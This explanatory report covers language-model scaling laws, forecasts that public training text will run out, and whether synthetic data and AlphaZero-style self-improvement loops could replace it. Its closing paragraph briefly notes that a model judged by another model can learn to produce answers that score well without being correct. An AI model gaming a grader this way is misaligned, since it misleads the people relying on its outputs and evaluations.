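# Whether AI models can keep improving on training data made by earlier models, and whether a shortage of text blocks bigger ones

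## Why bigger models need more text

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers train it on a huge amount of text, most of it written by people and much of it from the public web, using a procedure that adjusts the program until its predictions improve. For years, developers got better models largely by increasing the size of the model, the computing used to train it and the amount of training text. They can buy more computing, but the text that people have written and made public is finite. Researchers disagree about whether a shortage of it will soon stop models from growing, or whether models can now write the training text for their successors.

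### What goes into a model

Models process text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) puts one token at about 0.8 English words, so a trillion tokens is about 800 billion words, or eight million novels of 100,000 words each. A model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable values inside it. A dense model uses all of its parameters on every token, while a sparse (or mixture-of-experts) model uses only some of them.

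Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not trained on. It is the average, over many tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct token. A model that always assigned the correct token a probability of one in six would have a loss of ln 6, or about 1.79.

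A pretrained model can continue a text but is not yet much use as an assistant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by more than 100 independent experts, describes the next stage, post-training. Developers train the model on chosen examples and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward may be based on human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, on a check that the answer is correct. Models that learn at this stage to write out long working before they answer are called reasoning models.

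Synthetic data is training data that a model produces, either by rewriting existing human text or by generating something new, such as a worked solution to a problem. Developers already use a lot of it in post-training. The harder question is whether it can also work for pretraining, which uses far more text.

### The scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from quantities such as the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls smoothly and predictably as both grow, and that returns diminish if one of them grows while the other stays fixed. Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, supplied the law on which most of the present argument rests. They trained more than 400 models,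 the smallest with about 70 million parameters and the largest with some 16 billion, gave each one between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the final losses:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other five letters are fitted constants.

E is the loss that would remain for an ideal predictor. It is above zero because several different words could reasonably come next in most sentences. A/N^a is the penalty for a finite model, since even a perfectly trained model with N parameters falls short of the ideal. B/D^b is the penalty for finite training, since the model is trained on only a sample of the language and adjusted only a limited number of times. Because the two penalties are added together, enlarging the model shrinks A/N^a but leaves B/D^b unchanged, so extra size cannot remove the loss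 that comes from too little text.

Researchers usually call this the Chinchilla law, after the model that the team built to test it. Its constants exist in two versions:

| | E | A | B | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published in 2022 | 1.69 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| As refitted in 2024 | 1.82 | 482.0 | 2085.4 | 0.348 | 0.366 |

The refitted constants are the better ones to use. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from a graph and found that the published constants fit them poorly. Most of the error arose because the fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the original paper's lead authors confirmed, and rounding b to 0.28 made the predictions still less accurate. The published constants imply that a model should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the refitted ones imply about 20,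 which is the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla itself and agrees with the two other estimation methods in their paper.

With the refitted constants, E is the uncertainty of choosing among about six equally likely tokens. Doubling the parameters cuts the size penalty by about 21%, and doubling the tokens cuts the text penalty by about 22%.

The last ingredient is cost. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training, and a simple rule gives it approximately:

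C ≈ 6ND

A dense model with N parameters performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to process a token, or 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, or 4N, so training on D tokens takes about 6ND operations. Hoffmann and colleagues compared this estimate with a fuller count for six models and found that the two differed by at most 10%.

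### Why tokens rise along with parameters

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. The compute-optimal choice gives the lowest loss for that amount of compute.

Gopher, from 2021, had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla used about the same compute but had a quarter of the parameters, 70 billion, and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Under the refitted law, Gopher's size penalty is about 0.050 and its text penalty about 0.132, so most of its avoidable loss came from a lack of text, which its size did not reduce. Chinchilla's size penalty is about 0.081 and its text penalty about 0.075, which is a smaller total, split much more evenly.

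In general, because compute is proportional to N times D, one per cent more parameters takes as much extra compute as one per cent more tokens. If the extra tokens would lower the loss by more than the extra parameters, the developer should shift compute towards tokens until both would lower it equally. This happens where a × A/N^a equals b × B/D^b. If a and b were equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters would be the same for every compute budget. They are close to equal, so the ratio changes only slowly, and the best values of N and D each grow roughly as the square root of compute.

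Kaplan and colleagues had given different advice in 2020, concluding that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times bigger but use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Most of the large models that followed, including GPT-3 and Gopher, were therefore trained on about 300 billion tokens regardless of size. Hoffmann and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to a technical choice. The earlier team had used the same schedule in all its runs for shrinking the adjustments made to the model during training, which made shorter runs look worse than they needed to be. If the 2020 recipe had been right, a shortage of text would be a much more distant worry, because a thousandfold increase in compute would have required only about six times as much text.

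Chinchilla, which followed the newer recipe, did better in the direct test. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. The team acknowledged that this compares only one pair of large models, but other groups have since also found that tokens and parameters should grow at about the same rate.

### A worked example

At 20 tokens per parameter, a dense model with 1 trillion parameters needs 20 trillion tokens, or about 16 trillion words. Training it takes 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. These figures are close to Hoffmann and colleagues' own projection of 21.2 trillion tokens and 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP for a model of this size.

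Now multiply the compute by ten. Parameters and tokens each rise by the square root of ten, which is about 3.2.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10^26 | 1 trillion | 20 trillion |
| 1.2 × 10^27 | 3.2 trillion | 63 trillion |
| 1.2 × 10^28 | 10 trillion | 200 trillion |

These figures extend the law far beyond the models it was fitted to, the largest of which had about 16 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw a slight bend in their results at high compute, which suggested that the best model for a very large compute budget may be smaller than the law predicts and trained on more text.

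The best ratio of tokens to parameters is not always 20. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work in which a lower ratio was best for higher-quality text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but does not account for the cost of running the model afterwards. A dense model takes about 2N operations to generate each token, so a company with many users has good reason to train a smaller model on far more text than the ratio prescribes. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 was trained on close to 100 times the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter.

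Sparse models complicate the count again because they have two sizes, the total number of parameters and the number used for each token. Eric Tramel, a researcher at the chip maker NVIDIA, reports in a lecture (Tramel (2026), in *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*) that the leading models are now all sparse and that the text they need grows with their total parameters. On that view, sparsity reduces the computing a model needs but not the amount of text.

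In the law, D counts fresh tokens, each of which the model sees only once. The recipe also assumes that a developer can always get more of them. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) argues that this assumption is becoming inaccurate because compute is growing faster than the supply of high-quality text.

### Three claims under one name

This worry is usually called the "data wall". The blogger Dynomight describes it as the suggestion that AI progress might falter once training sets approach all the text that exists. People often use the term for three claims at once, though each needs separate evidence.

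One claim is that unused public human text will run out. This is a forecast about supply and demand, and it could be true without implying anything else. Villalobos and colleagues expect the largest training sets to match the whole usable stock of this text between 2026 and 2032 if trends continue.

Another claim is that bigger models will no longer be worth training once public text runs out. This follows only if nothing else can replace fresh human text as the D in the formula, whether repeated passes over old text, private text, images or synthetic data. It also depends on whether the gain from a larger model justifies the compute, since the law still predicts some gain when the text stays the same. Villalobos and colleagues state that running out of public text need not hold up scaling, and they count synthetic data among the most promising ways around the shortage.

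The most sweeping claim, that AI progress itself will stop, also assumes that progress depends on pretraining ever larger models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives some reason to doubt this assumption, at least for the recent past. It reports that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from using more computation when models are run, and less from model size alone. A person could therefore accept that larger pretraining runs will stop being worthwhile and still expect AI systems to improve.

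Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in December 2024 that pretraining in its familiar form would end because "we have but one internet". A year later, Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, wrote that there were "No walls in sight!" The essay *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that natural text will run out around 2029, and says progress could be slower for decades if reasoning training does not create new and general abilities. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that data shortages will slow AI progress but will not prevent a runaway acceleration. Tramel says developers already use synthetic text when pretraining leading models.

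## The case that training text will run out

The forecast that developers will soon use up public human text depends on how much usable text exists and how fast training sets are growing. Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated both. Epoch AI puts the stock of text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and gives an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032 for when a training set will be as large as that stock.

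### How much text there is

Nobody has a full list of the web's pages, so the team estimated the size of Google's index. They picked 100 words, from common to rare, and measured how often each occurs in a large sample of web text. Then they looked up how many results Google reports for each word. If a word occurs on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index holds about 250 billion pages. The estimates from the 100 words varied widely. The median was 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1,200 billion.

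An average page in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. Combining these values with the central estimate for the number of web pages gives about 440 trillion tokens. The team's own figure is 510 trillion, the median of a simulation that draws each quantity from its full range of uncertainty.

As a check, they also made an estimate based on internet users rather than web pages. By this estimate, users uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024, and about 3,100 trillion over all the years of internet use. They treat that total as an upper limit because it includes text behind logins.

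Much of this text is too poor to train on. In one study that Villalobos and colleagues drew on, researchers filtered Common Crawl to a fifth of its size, then got their best model by discarding half of what was left. From this and similar work, Villalobos and colleagues judged that 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text is worth using. They then raised their estimate of the usable supply, because a model can learn from the same text more than once. Experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues suggested that repetition can make a text worth at most 3 to 15 times its size. Villalobos and colleagues capped the factor at 5, since the upper end would take a very large number of passes.

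Using rough middle values, about a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens, or 100 trillion, is distinct, usable text. Allowing for threefold repetition raises that to the headline figure of about 300 trillion, so by this estimate about two-thirds of the headline figure is repeated text.

### How fast training sets grow

The team averaged two projections of demand. The first fits a line to the training set sizes of about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024, which grew by a factor of 2.4 a year. The second starts from forecasts of the largest training run anyone will be able to afford and assumes 20 tokens per parameter. It follows the first closely until about 2030, then slows as money, chips and electricity become harder to find. Public text grows by at most 10% a year. On the median estimate, the combined projection of demand reaches the stock of public text in 2028.

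The table reproduces the simpler of the two projections. It starts from 10 trillion tokens in 2024, which the team took as typical of the largest training sets at the time. For comparison, it also lists some of the largest training sets that developers have disclosed since.

| Year | Trend at 2.4 times a year (trillion tokens) | Large disclosed training set (trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10 | 15 (Llama 3) |
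| 2025 | 24 | 40 (Llama 4 Scout) |
| 2026 | 58 | 33 (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) |
| 2027 | 138 | |
| 2028 | 332 | |

The forecast date depends little on the size of the stock. In 2022 the same group predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024, based on a stock of about 10 trillion tokens. It later raised its estimate of the stock about thirtyfold, after finding that carefully filtered web text can beat books and other curated sources, and that several passes over the same text do little harm. The forecast date moved by only four years, because the amount of text used in training grows 2.4 times a year and so rises about thirtyfold in that time. A critic can fairly say that the forecast has already failed once, but at that growth rate the stock would have to be underestimated by a factor of several thousand to delay the date by a decade.

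The date depends on how developers train their models. Many train a smaller model on extra text to make it cheaper to run. Epoch AI calculates that if they use five times the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter, the text will run out in 2027. With a hundred times the optimal number, it would have run out in 2025.

Tamay Besiroglu, one of the paper's authors, told Fortune (2024) that once a developer hits this limit, "you can't really scale up your models efficiently anymore". The developer could still train a bigger model on the same text, but the gain would be smaller.

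### How the forecast is faring

In 2025, developers disclosed larger training sets than the trend implied, but in 2026 the sets they disclosed were smaller than it implied. Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, both from spring 2025, used 36 trillion and 40 trillion tokens respectively. A year later, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its larger new model on 33 trillion tokens and its smaller one on 32 trillion. *GLM-5* (2026), from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, reported 28.5 trillion. Two models built with particular attention to Korean used fewer tokens, with 19.7 trillion reported in the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) and about 12.5 trillion in *Motif 3* (2026).

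None of these comes near 300 trillion tokens, and the top of the disclosed range has hardly moved since early 2025. This is only weak evidence against the forecast, because the developers with the most computing power, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do not disclose how much text they use, and the forecast is mainly about their training runs. A short pause would also make little difference. If training sets began growing by a factor of 2.4 a year again in mid-2026, starting from DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens, they would reach 300 trillion around the end of 2028.

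A plateau at 30 to 40 trillion tokens could also mean that good text is already hard to find. If about 100 trillion distinct usable tokens exist, these runs have used up to two-fifths of them, depending on how much text they repeat. The technical reports describe efforts to find more. Zhipu's team trained a classifier to pick out pages with useful knowledge from web text of middling or low quality. Solar Open's developers built a system for extracting text from PDF files, which yielded 0.4 trillion tokens, and collected another 0.4 trillion by hand in finance, law and medicine, while they generated 4.5 trillion tokens of synthetic data, nearly a quarter of the training set.

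The supply of new text is also getting worse in ways that the 2024 estimate only partly reflects. In December 2024, Nature reported on an audit led by Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that covered three widely used collections of web text. In the best and most heavily used part of these collections, the share of tokens that website owners had closed to particular crawlers rose from under 3% in 2023 to between 20% and 33% in 2024. TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* ("AI companies are buying up old books in bulk", 2026) cites a finding from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that models have generated just over half of newly published web content since early 2025. These trends don't remove text that developers have already collected, but they make it less likely that the web will replenish the stock.

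### How large a training run the stock can supply

The stock can also be expressed as the compute needed to train a model on all of it. Training takes about 6ND FLOP, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, this becomes 0.3 × D², or 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP for 300 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues give 5 × 10^28 because they take the stock to be nearer 400 trillion tokens by the time training sets reach its size.

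The largest known training run in Epoch AI's summary of AI trends, which has figures up to late 2025, is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Three hundred trillion tokens could supply a run 54 times as large. According to the same summary, the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, runs would reach 54 times Grok 4's size in about two and a half years.

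All of this assumes dense models, but the leading models are now sparse. Vladimir Nesov argues in *Slowdown After 2028*, written in spring 2025, that training sparse models will use up the available text much sooner.

The scaling law suggests why sparse models should be trained on more tokens per active parameter. The compute needed for each token depends on the active parameters, the ones the model uses on that token, but how much the model can learn also depends on the parameters it uses only on other tokens. A sparse model therefore has a smaller size penalty, A/N^a, than a dense model with the same number of active parameters, but the same text penalty, B/D^b. A larger share of its avoidable loss comes from a lack of text, so its developer should spend more of the compute on tokens. If sparsity makes a model perform like a dense one with k times as many parameters, and the exponents a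 and b are equal, the best number of tokens per active parameter also rises k times.

Nesov takes his multiples from a January 2025 study of scaling laws for sparse models. A model that used one-eighth of its parameters on each token needed about 3 times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model, and one that used one thirty-second needed about 6 times as many. He applies these multiples to a baseline of 40 tokens per parameter, which Meta measured for the largest Llama 3 model, rather than Chinchilla's 20. For a very sparse model, this gives 6 × 40, or 240 tokens per active parameter.

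At that ratio, C ≈ D²/40, so 300 trillion tokens are enough for a run of only about 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP. That is between four and five times the compute used to train Grok 4, or less than a year of growth at the recent pace. Nesov expected the data centres under construction for 2026 to allow a run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP, which would need 400 trillion tokens. Repeating 40 trillion tokens five times would supply half of that. A run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 2028 or 2029 would need 1,400 trillion tokens, and he doubts that even 100 trillion tokens repeated 14 times would work well.

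Only the size of Nesov's multiplier is really in doubt, since it combines one study's measurements with one company's dataset and extends both to much larger runs. The disclosed models offer a partial check, and they use even more text than he suggests:

| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens per total parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | about 670 | about 21 |
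| GLM-5 | 40 billion | 744 billion | 28.5 trillion | about 710 | about 38 |

The last two columns are calculated from the developers' figures. DeepSeek's ratio of tokens to total parameters is close to Chinchilla's 20, which fits Tramel's claim that the text a sparse model needs grows with its total size. But developers may choose these ratios to make their models cheap to run, so the table does not show that 670 tokens per active parameter gives the lowest loss.

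DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining run used a lot of text for its fairly modest compute. The 6ND rule estimates compute as six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens, which gives about 10^25 FLOP for this run, roughly a fiftieth of the estimate for Grok 4. A run with Grok 4's compute and DeepSeek's ratio of tokens to active parameters would need about 240 trillion tokens, most of the estimated stock of text.

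### A slowdown after 2028

Nesov forecasts a slowdown based on shortages of both text and money. He estimates that the computing power of the largest training systems grew by a factor of about 3.55 a year from 2022 to 2026. Better chips account for a factor of about 1.4, and higher spending for the rest. If the trend continued, a leading system would cost about $140 billion in 2028, which he considers barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030. He thinks nobody will pay the 2030 price unless AI has become an overwhelming commercial success.

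If spending stops rising, growth falls back to about 1.4 times a year. Repeating the roughly 2,000-fold increase he projects for 2022 to 2028 would then take until about 2050. The second increase would improve pretraining less than the first, because there would be no new natural text to train on.

The forecast assumes that reasoning training does not create new abilities and that AI will not have reached some decisive level of ability by about 2030. One reader replied that a slowdown would not become obvious until 2031 or 2032, because developers take a few years to learn to use new computing power well. Another doubted the allowance for repetition, because the experiments behind it used fewer than a trillion tokens. A set of 40 trillion may already contain the same ideas many times in different words, so training on it five times might add less than Nesov assumes. Nesov replied that selective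 repetition could be better than adding poor new text, and that some documents deserve many more passes than others.

### "Peak data"

Two well-known figures in the industry have said that the shortage has already arrived. One of them, Sutskever, predicted in a December 2024 talk that pretraining in its current form would end. The talk came amid reports that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, had disappointed. Sutskever said that the field had reached "peak data", and compared data to a fossil fuel because the supply of text would not grow as computing power did. He named agents, synthetic data and more computation when a model answers as possible replacements.

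A month later, Elon Musk, who founded xAI, went further, saying in a livestream reported by TRT World that in 2024 developers had "exhausted basically the cumulative sum of human knowledge" in training. He concluded that only synthetic data could make up the difference, with a model writing an essay or proposing a thesis and then grading its own work. He acknowledged that this is difficult because models invent things, and it is hard to tell whether an answer is real.

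Taken literally, Musk's claim is hard to reconcile with the available figures. Llama 3, one of the largest disclosed runs of 2024, used 15 trillion tokens, perhaps a seventh of the distinct usable text on the public web. Villalobos and colleagues inferred from GPT-4's estimated compute that it used about 13 trillion. The claim is more believable if it means that developers had used most of the text they thought best, but neither man published figures that would settle this. Their statements are better evidence of what people inside leading laboratories believed than of how much text was left. Both men immediately went on to discuss what could replace it.

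### What the count leaves out

One objection is that the 300 trillion tokens cover only public web text and leave out private messages, printed books, photographs and video. Villalobos and colleagues made rough estimates of most of these, before any filtering for quality. The row for books comes from a separate calculation, explained below.

| Source | Approximate size in tokens |
|---|---|
| Closed social platforms | 760 trillion |
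| Instant messages | more than 1,000 trillion |
| Email | 625 trillion a year |
| Images | 300 trillion |
| Video | 1,350 trillion |
| One copy of every book in a catalogue of 111 million | 14 trillion |

These estimates are accurate to within a factor of ten at best. For social platforms, the team estimated the text on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and Reddit, divided each figure by that site's share of web traffic, and averaged the results. For messages, they started from 100 billion a day on Meta's apps. They seem to have converted words to tokens by multiplying by 0.8 words per token instead of dividing, which gave 4.5 tokens for an average message instead of about 7. Multiplying their stated inputs for video also gives about three times the published total. But when demand grows 2.4 times a year, a threefold error in a stock shifts the date that text runs out by little more than a year.

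That same growth is the main answer to the objection that developers could turn to private text. Villalobos told Nature that there are probably another quadrillion tokens (1,000 trillion) of proprietary content, much of it duplicated or of poor quality, and that using all of it would delay the shortage by a year and a half. Even a tenfold increase in the stock would delay it by only about three years. No developer could get all the private text anyway, because it belongs to rival companies and the people who wrote it did not expect anyone to train a model on it.

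Companies train on some of the data they hold. Meta told Nature that it trains on audio and images from its virtual-reality headset. The transcription service OtterAI trains on transcripts after removing identifying details, but Zoom's terms rule out training on customers' content. OpenAI said that it obtains non-public data through partnerships but did not say how much. Licensed archives could be valuable but small, and there is no public figure for their total size.

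Books are the most visible new source of text. TMTPost, drawing on the news site 404 Media and court documents, reports that AI companies buy used books through intermediaries in orders of 1,000 to a million. Workers cut off the spines, feed the pages through fast scanners and destroy what is left. Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars on millions of printed books within a year. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that scanning purchased books to train a model was fair use, but that downloading pirated copies infringed copyright. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion. Some publishers now receive offers of about $10 a book for a permanent training licence.

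Books would add little text compared with the web. A book of 100,000 words is about 125,000 tokens, so two million books contain about 0.25 trillion. ISBNdb, the trading company named in the article, lists more than 111 million books. Scanning one copy of each would yield about 14 trillion tokens, and licensing them all at $10 each would cost about $1.1 billion. Adding those tokens to 100 trillion tokens of distinct web text would postpone the shortage by less than two months at the trend rate of growth. Books are attractive for their quality, since they are edited, cover obscure subjects and, if printed before 2022, contain almost no text from modern language models.

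Paying people to write more would be far too slow and expensive. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

Video is the best candidate for easing the shortage, because cameras can produce it without anyone having to write. Manufacturers made 7 billion image sensors in 2020. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that if all of them recorded continuously, they would produce about a thousand times as much video in a year as is now on the web. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued that a four-year-old has taken in 50 times as much data through the eyes as a language model gets from 10 trillion tokens of text.

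Video may replace less text than its token count suggests. Villalobos and colleagues assume that a second of video is equivalent to 30 tokens of text, but the speech in it amounts to 4 or 5 at most. Most of those tokens therefore represent pictures, which can substitute for text only if learning to predict them also makes a model better at language. The team cites one study in which training on an even mix of text and other kinds of data improved results on both. They say that nobody has yet measured this effect well enough to predict how much text such data could replace.

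## The case that each model can make the data for the next

Sutskever and Musk both proposed synthetic data as a replacement for scarce human text. How long it could replace human text depends on whether the data improves as the models do. Optimists expect a loop in which each model trains on data made by the previous one, then makes better data for the next.

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, made this case in a January 2025 online comment about o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, released a few months earlier. The model gave better answers the more working it wrote out, but that made it expensive to run. Branwen argued that much of the point of such a model was to generate training data for the next one, not to serve customers. When o1 reaches a right answer after a long search, its developer can cut the dead ends from the transcript and train a successor, such as o3, on what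 remains. The successor then learns to reach the solution more directly.

If he is right, a developer has little reason to sell its most expensive models. Few customers would pay ten times as much for a slightly better answer, but the developer might if it could also use the answer to improve its next model. The largest data centres would mostly search for solutions, since training on the results takes little compute by comparison. Outsiders would see only smaller, cheaper models trained to imitate the large ones.

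Branwen was inferring all this from outside OpenAI, and he had not yet seen far transfer, where skill gained in one area carries over to very different ones. Being very good at programming, for example, does not make a model good at booking plane tickets. Without far transfer, he wrote, this kind of training might raise benchmark scores once and then leave progress at its usual pace. He thought OpenAI was probably too optimistic about how widely the gains would spread, but he thought mastering mathematics and programming alone would still be a huge step.

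### One turn of the loop

A round should begin with a set of problems that the current model usually fails but sometimes solves. The model learns little from problems it always solves, and it produces no correct examples for problems it never solves.

The developer then has the model attempt each problem many times. If a fraction p of attempts succeed, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

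1 − (1 − p)^n

When one attempt in a thousand succeeds, 1,000 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one correct solution, and 3,000 give a 95% chance.

Next, the developer selects the successful attempts, usually with a verifier. A verifier is anything that determines whether an output is right, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests. Branwen thought developers should be lenient at first. If only one attempt in a thousand reaches the right answer, also requiring every step to be rigorous could leave nothing to train on. Once the model succeeds more often, the developer can go back to the easier problems and insist on shorter or stricter solutions.

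The developer also cleans the selected solutions, for example by having another model delete irrelevant passages. But one reader objected that a model can fail to learn from a reasoning trace, the written work on a problem, after someone has reordered it or kept only the successful part. The unsuccessful parts may be useful because they show how to notice a mistake and recover from it.

Finally, the developer trains a model on the cleaned solutions. Suppose this raises the success rate on these problems from one in a thousand to one in twenty. The new model then has a 99% chance of solving a problem at least once in 100 attempts, whereas the old model would have needed about 5,000. In the next round, the developer can use the saved compute on problems that the old model would almost never have solved.

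### Why a model can learn from its own output

In *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good*, Branwen argues that a model can learn from its own output even if the output contains no new information, because the output can record the results of computation. For example, the best moves in chess follow from the rules, so in principle a record of games played by Stockfish, a superhuman chess program, adds no information to the rules. But Stockfish had to do a great deal of search to find those moves. A language model trained on the games can learn to play well without searching, because training stores some of the results of that search in its parameters.

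Selecting one output from 1,024 adds at most ten bits of information, the equivalent of ten yes-or-no choices. That is very little compared with the length of the text, but the model can learn from it which of its approaches work. The information comes from the person or program that chooses, so an unreliable judge will pass on its mistakes. According to Branwen, a model trained on the best of n outputs learns to do in one attempt what previously took n copies of it.

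Old outputs can also contain facts that the new model's developer could not otherwise get. For instance, a user may have given the old model a private document and published the model's summary of it.

The loop needs training as well as search because longer searches bring diminishing returns. A weak model soon uses most of its extra attempts on unpromising ideas. Training it on the successful attempts makes it more likely to try better ideas early, which makes the next search more productive.

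### Reasoning traces and pretraining text

A developer can use the loop's output in post-training, as reasoning traces, or in pretraining, as part of the general text. Pretraining needs far more of it. In the earlier worked example, ten times the compute required 63 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion. If a cleaned trace were 10,000 tokens long, the extra 43 trillion tokens would require 4.3 billion traces, and they would need to cover far more than mathematics and programming.

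Better traces can improve a model without making it bigger, but the loop gets around a shortage of text for bigger models only if its output also works in pretraining. A participant in the discussion of Branwen's comment described how that might happen. A developer would train a pretrained model to reason, have it generate a large amount of output, pretrain a larger model on that output, and then train the larger model to reason. Branwen agreed that nothing in the method requires the successor to be the same size. Another participant, however, believed that o1 and o3 were both built on GPT-4o. If so, the step from o1 to o3 is evidence about reasoning traces but not about pretraining larger models.

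In another forum exchange in early 2025, one participant argued that o3 made much larger pretraining runs more likely, mainly because its success would help to pay for them. Another asked whether the argument relied on reasoning models to produce the text. The first participant, who expected pretraining to grow 500-fold by 2028, was not counting on that. They replied that natural text would last until some time between 2026 and 2028, and that synthetic text that could replace it in pretraining had yet to be invented. The second thought that OpenAI's reasoning models might be able to produce it.

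### What Altman and Zuckerberg have said

In a May 2023 recording played in WBUR's *What happens when you train your AI on AI-generated data?*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that things should be all right once a model is "smart enough to make good synthetic data". He called this threshold the "synthetic data event horizon".

A year later Altman was less enthusiastic about volume. The Decoder's *Sam Altman says OpenAI has enough data to train the next generation* reports him saying that OpenAI had experimented with generating large amounts of synthetic data, but that he would find it "very strange" if the best training method involved a quadrillion synthetic tokens. A quadrillion tokens is more than three times Epoch AI's central estimate of the stock of public human text. Altman said the main question was how to learn more from less data.

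In June 2025, according to Fortune (2025), Altman wrote that humanity had "passed the event horizon" at which AI begins to improve itself. This claim is broader than his 2023 remark, because AI can help improve AI in ways other than making training data, such as writing code. It could be true even if synthetic text cannot replace human text in pretraining.

OpenAI has put some of this into practice. Sébastien Bubeck, one of its researchers, said the company used o3 to generate training data for GPT-5. Forward Future's *Inside GPT-5*, a summary of an interview with OpenAI's Mark Chen, describes a shift towards model-generated data, especially for programming, as human text runs short.

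Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2024 that he thought much of what people call training might come to consist of running models to generate synthetic data. That would make training compute harder to measure. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* notes that when a large model writes data for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the smaller model's training compute total should include the compute that trained the larger one.

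The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, then asked Zuckerberg why a model that produced better output would not become smarter, produce still better output, and so on. Zuckerberg said it could, within the limits of the model's architecture. He did not expect a model with 8 billion parameters to match the best models with hundreds of billions, however long the loop ran. He also thought chips and energy would constrain progress, and that a runaway loop was unlikely. In his view, the loop can improve each generation of models up to a limit, and further progress then requires a bigger or better-designed model.

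### The comparison with AlphaZero

Much of the hope that each model can make the data for the next comes from AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017. It learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, without any human games. A neural network suggested moves and estimated which side was winning. A search procedure used both to look ahead, and so chose better moves than the network would have alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the search's choices and the winner of each game. The improved network made the next search stronger, and the cycle continued until AlphaZero played better than any human.

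Nesov, who forecasts a slowdown after 2028, considered a similar possibility for language models in *OpenAI o1, Llama 4, and AlphaZero of LLMs*, which he wrote soon after the release of o1. AlphaZero had gained its abilities from compute alone, and o1 had shown that a model at the level of GPT-4 could learn to reason at length. Nesov worried that if someone combined the two, people could take models that seemed harmless when companies released them and make them far more capable.

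He saw human labelling, which is slow and hard to expand, as the main obstacle. He did not know how much labelling o1 had needed, but he expected models to become good enough at reading and judging text to do most of it themselves.

The discussion below his post describes how this could work. The process starts with a model that can judge results, such as whether a change to a program fixes the reported fault. Developers use those judgments to train a second model to estimate which reasoning steps lead to good results, and then train the original model to produce such steps. The loop can continue for as long as models can recognise good results that they can't yet produce, though nobody knew how long that would be.

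Nesov also pointed out that people outperform the largest Llama 3 model after taking in perhaps 10,000 times less natural data, although each person knows far fewer facts. That is good evidence that existing text could support much more capable systems. But people may have a better way of learning, so it is only weak evidence that today's models could become that capable by training on their own output.

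The comparison with AlphaZero has a serious weakness. A board game has fixed rules and a definite winner, so a computer can score each game perfectly with very little computation, and no move can produce a false win. A language model's answers are often judged by another model, and a model in training can learn to produce answers that score well without being correct.

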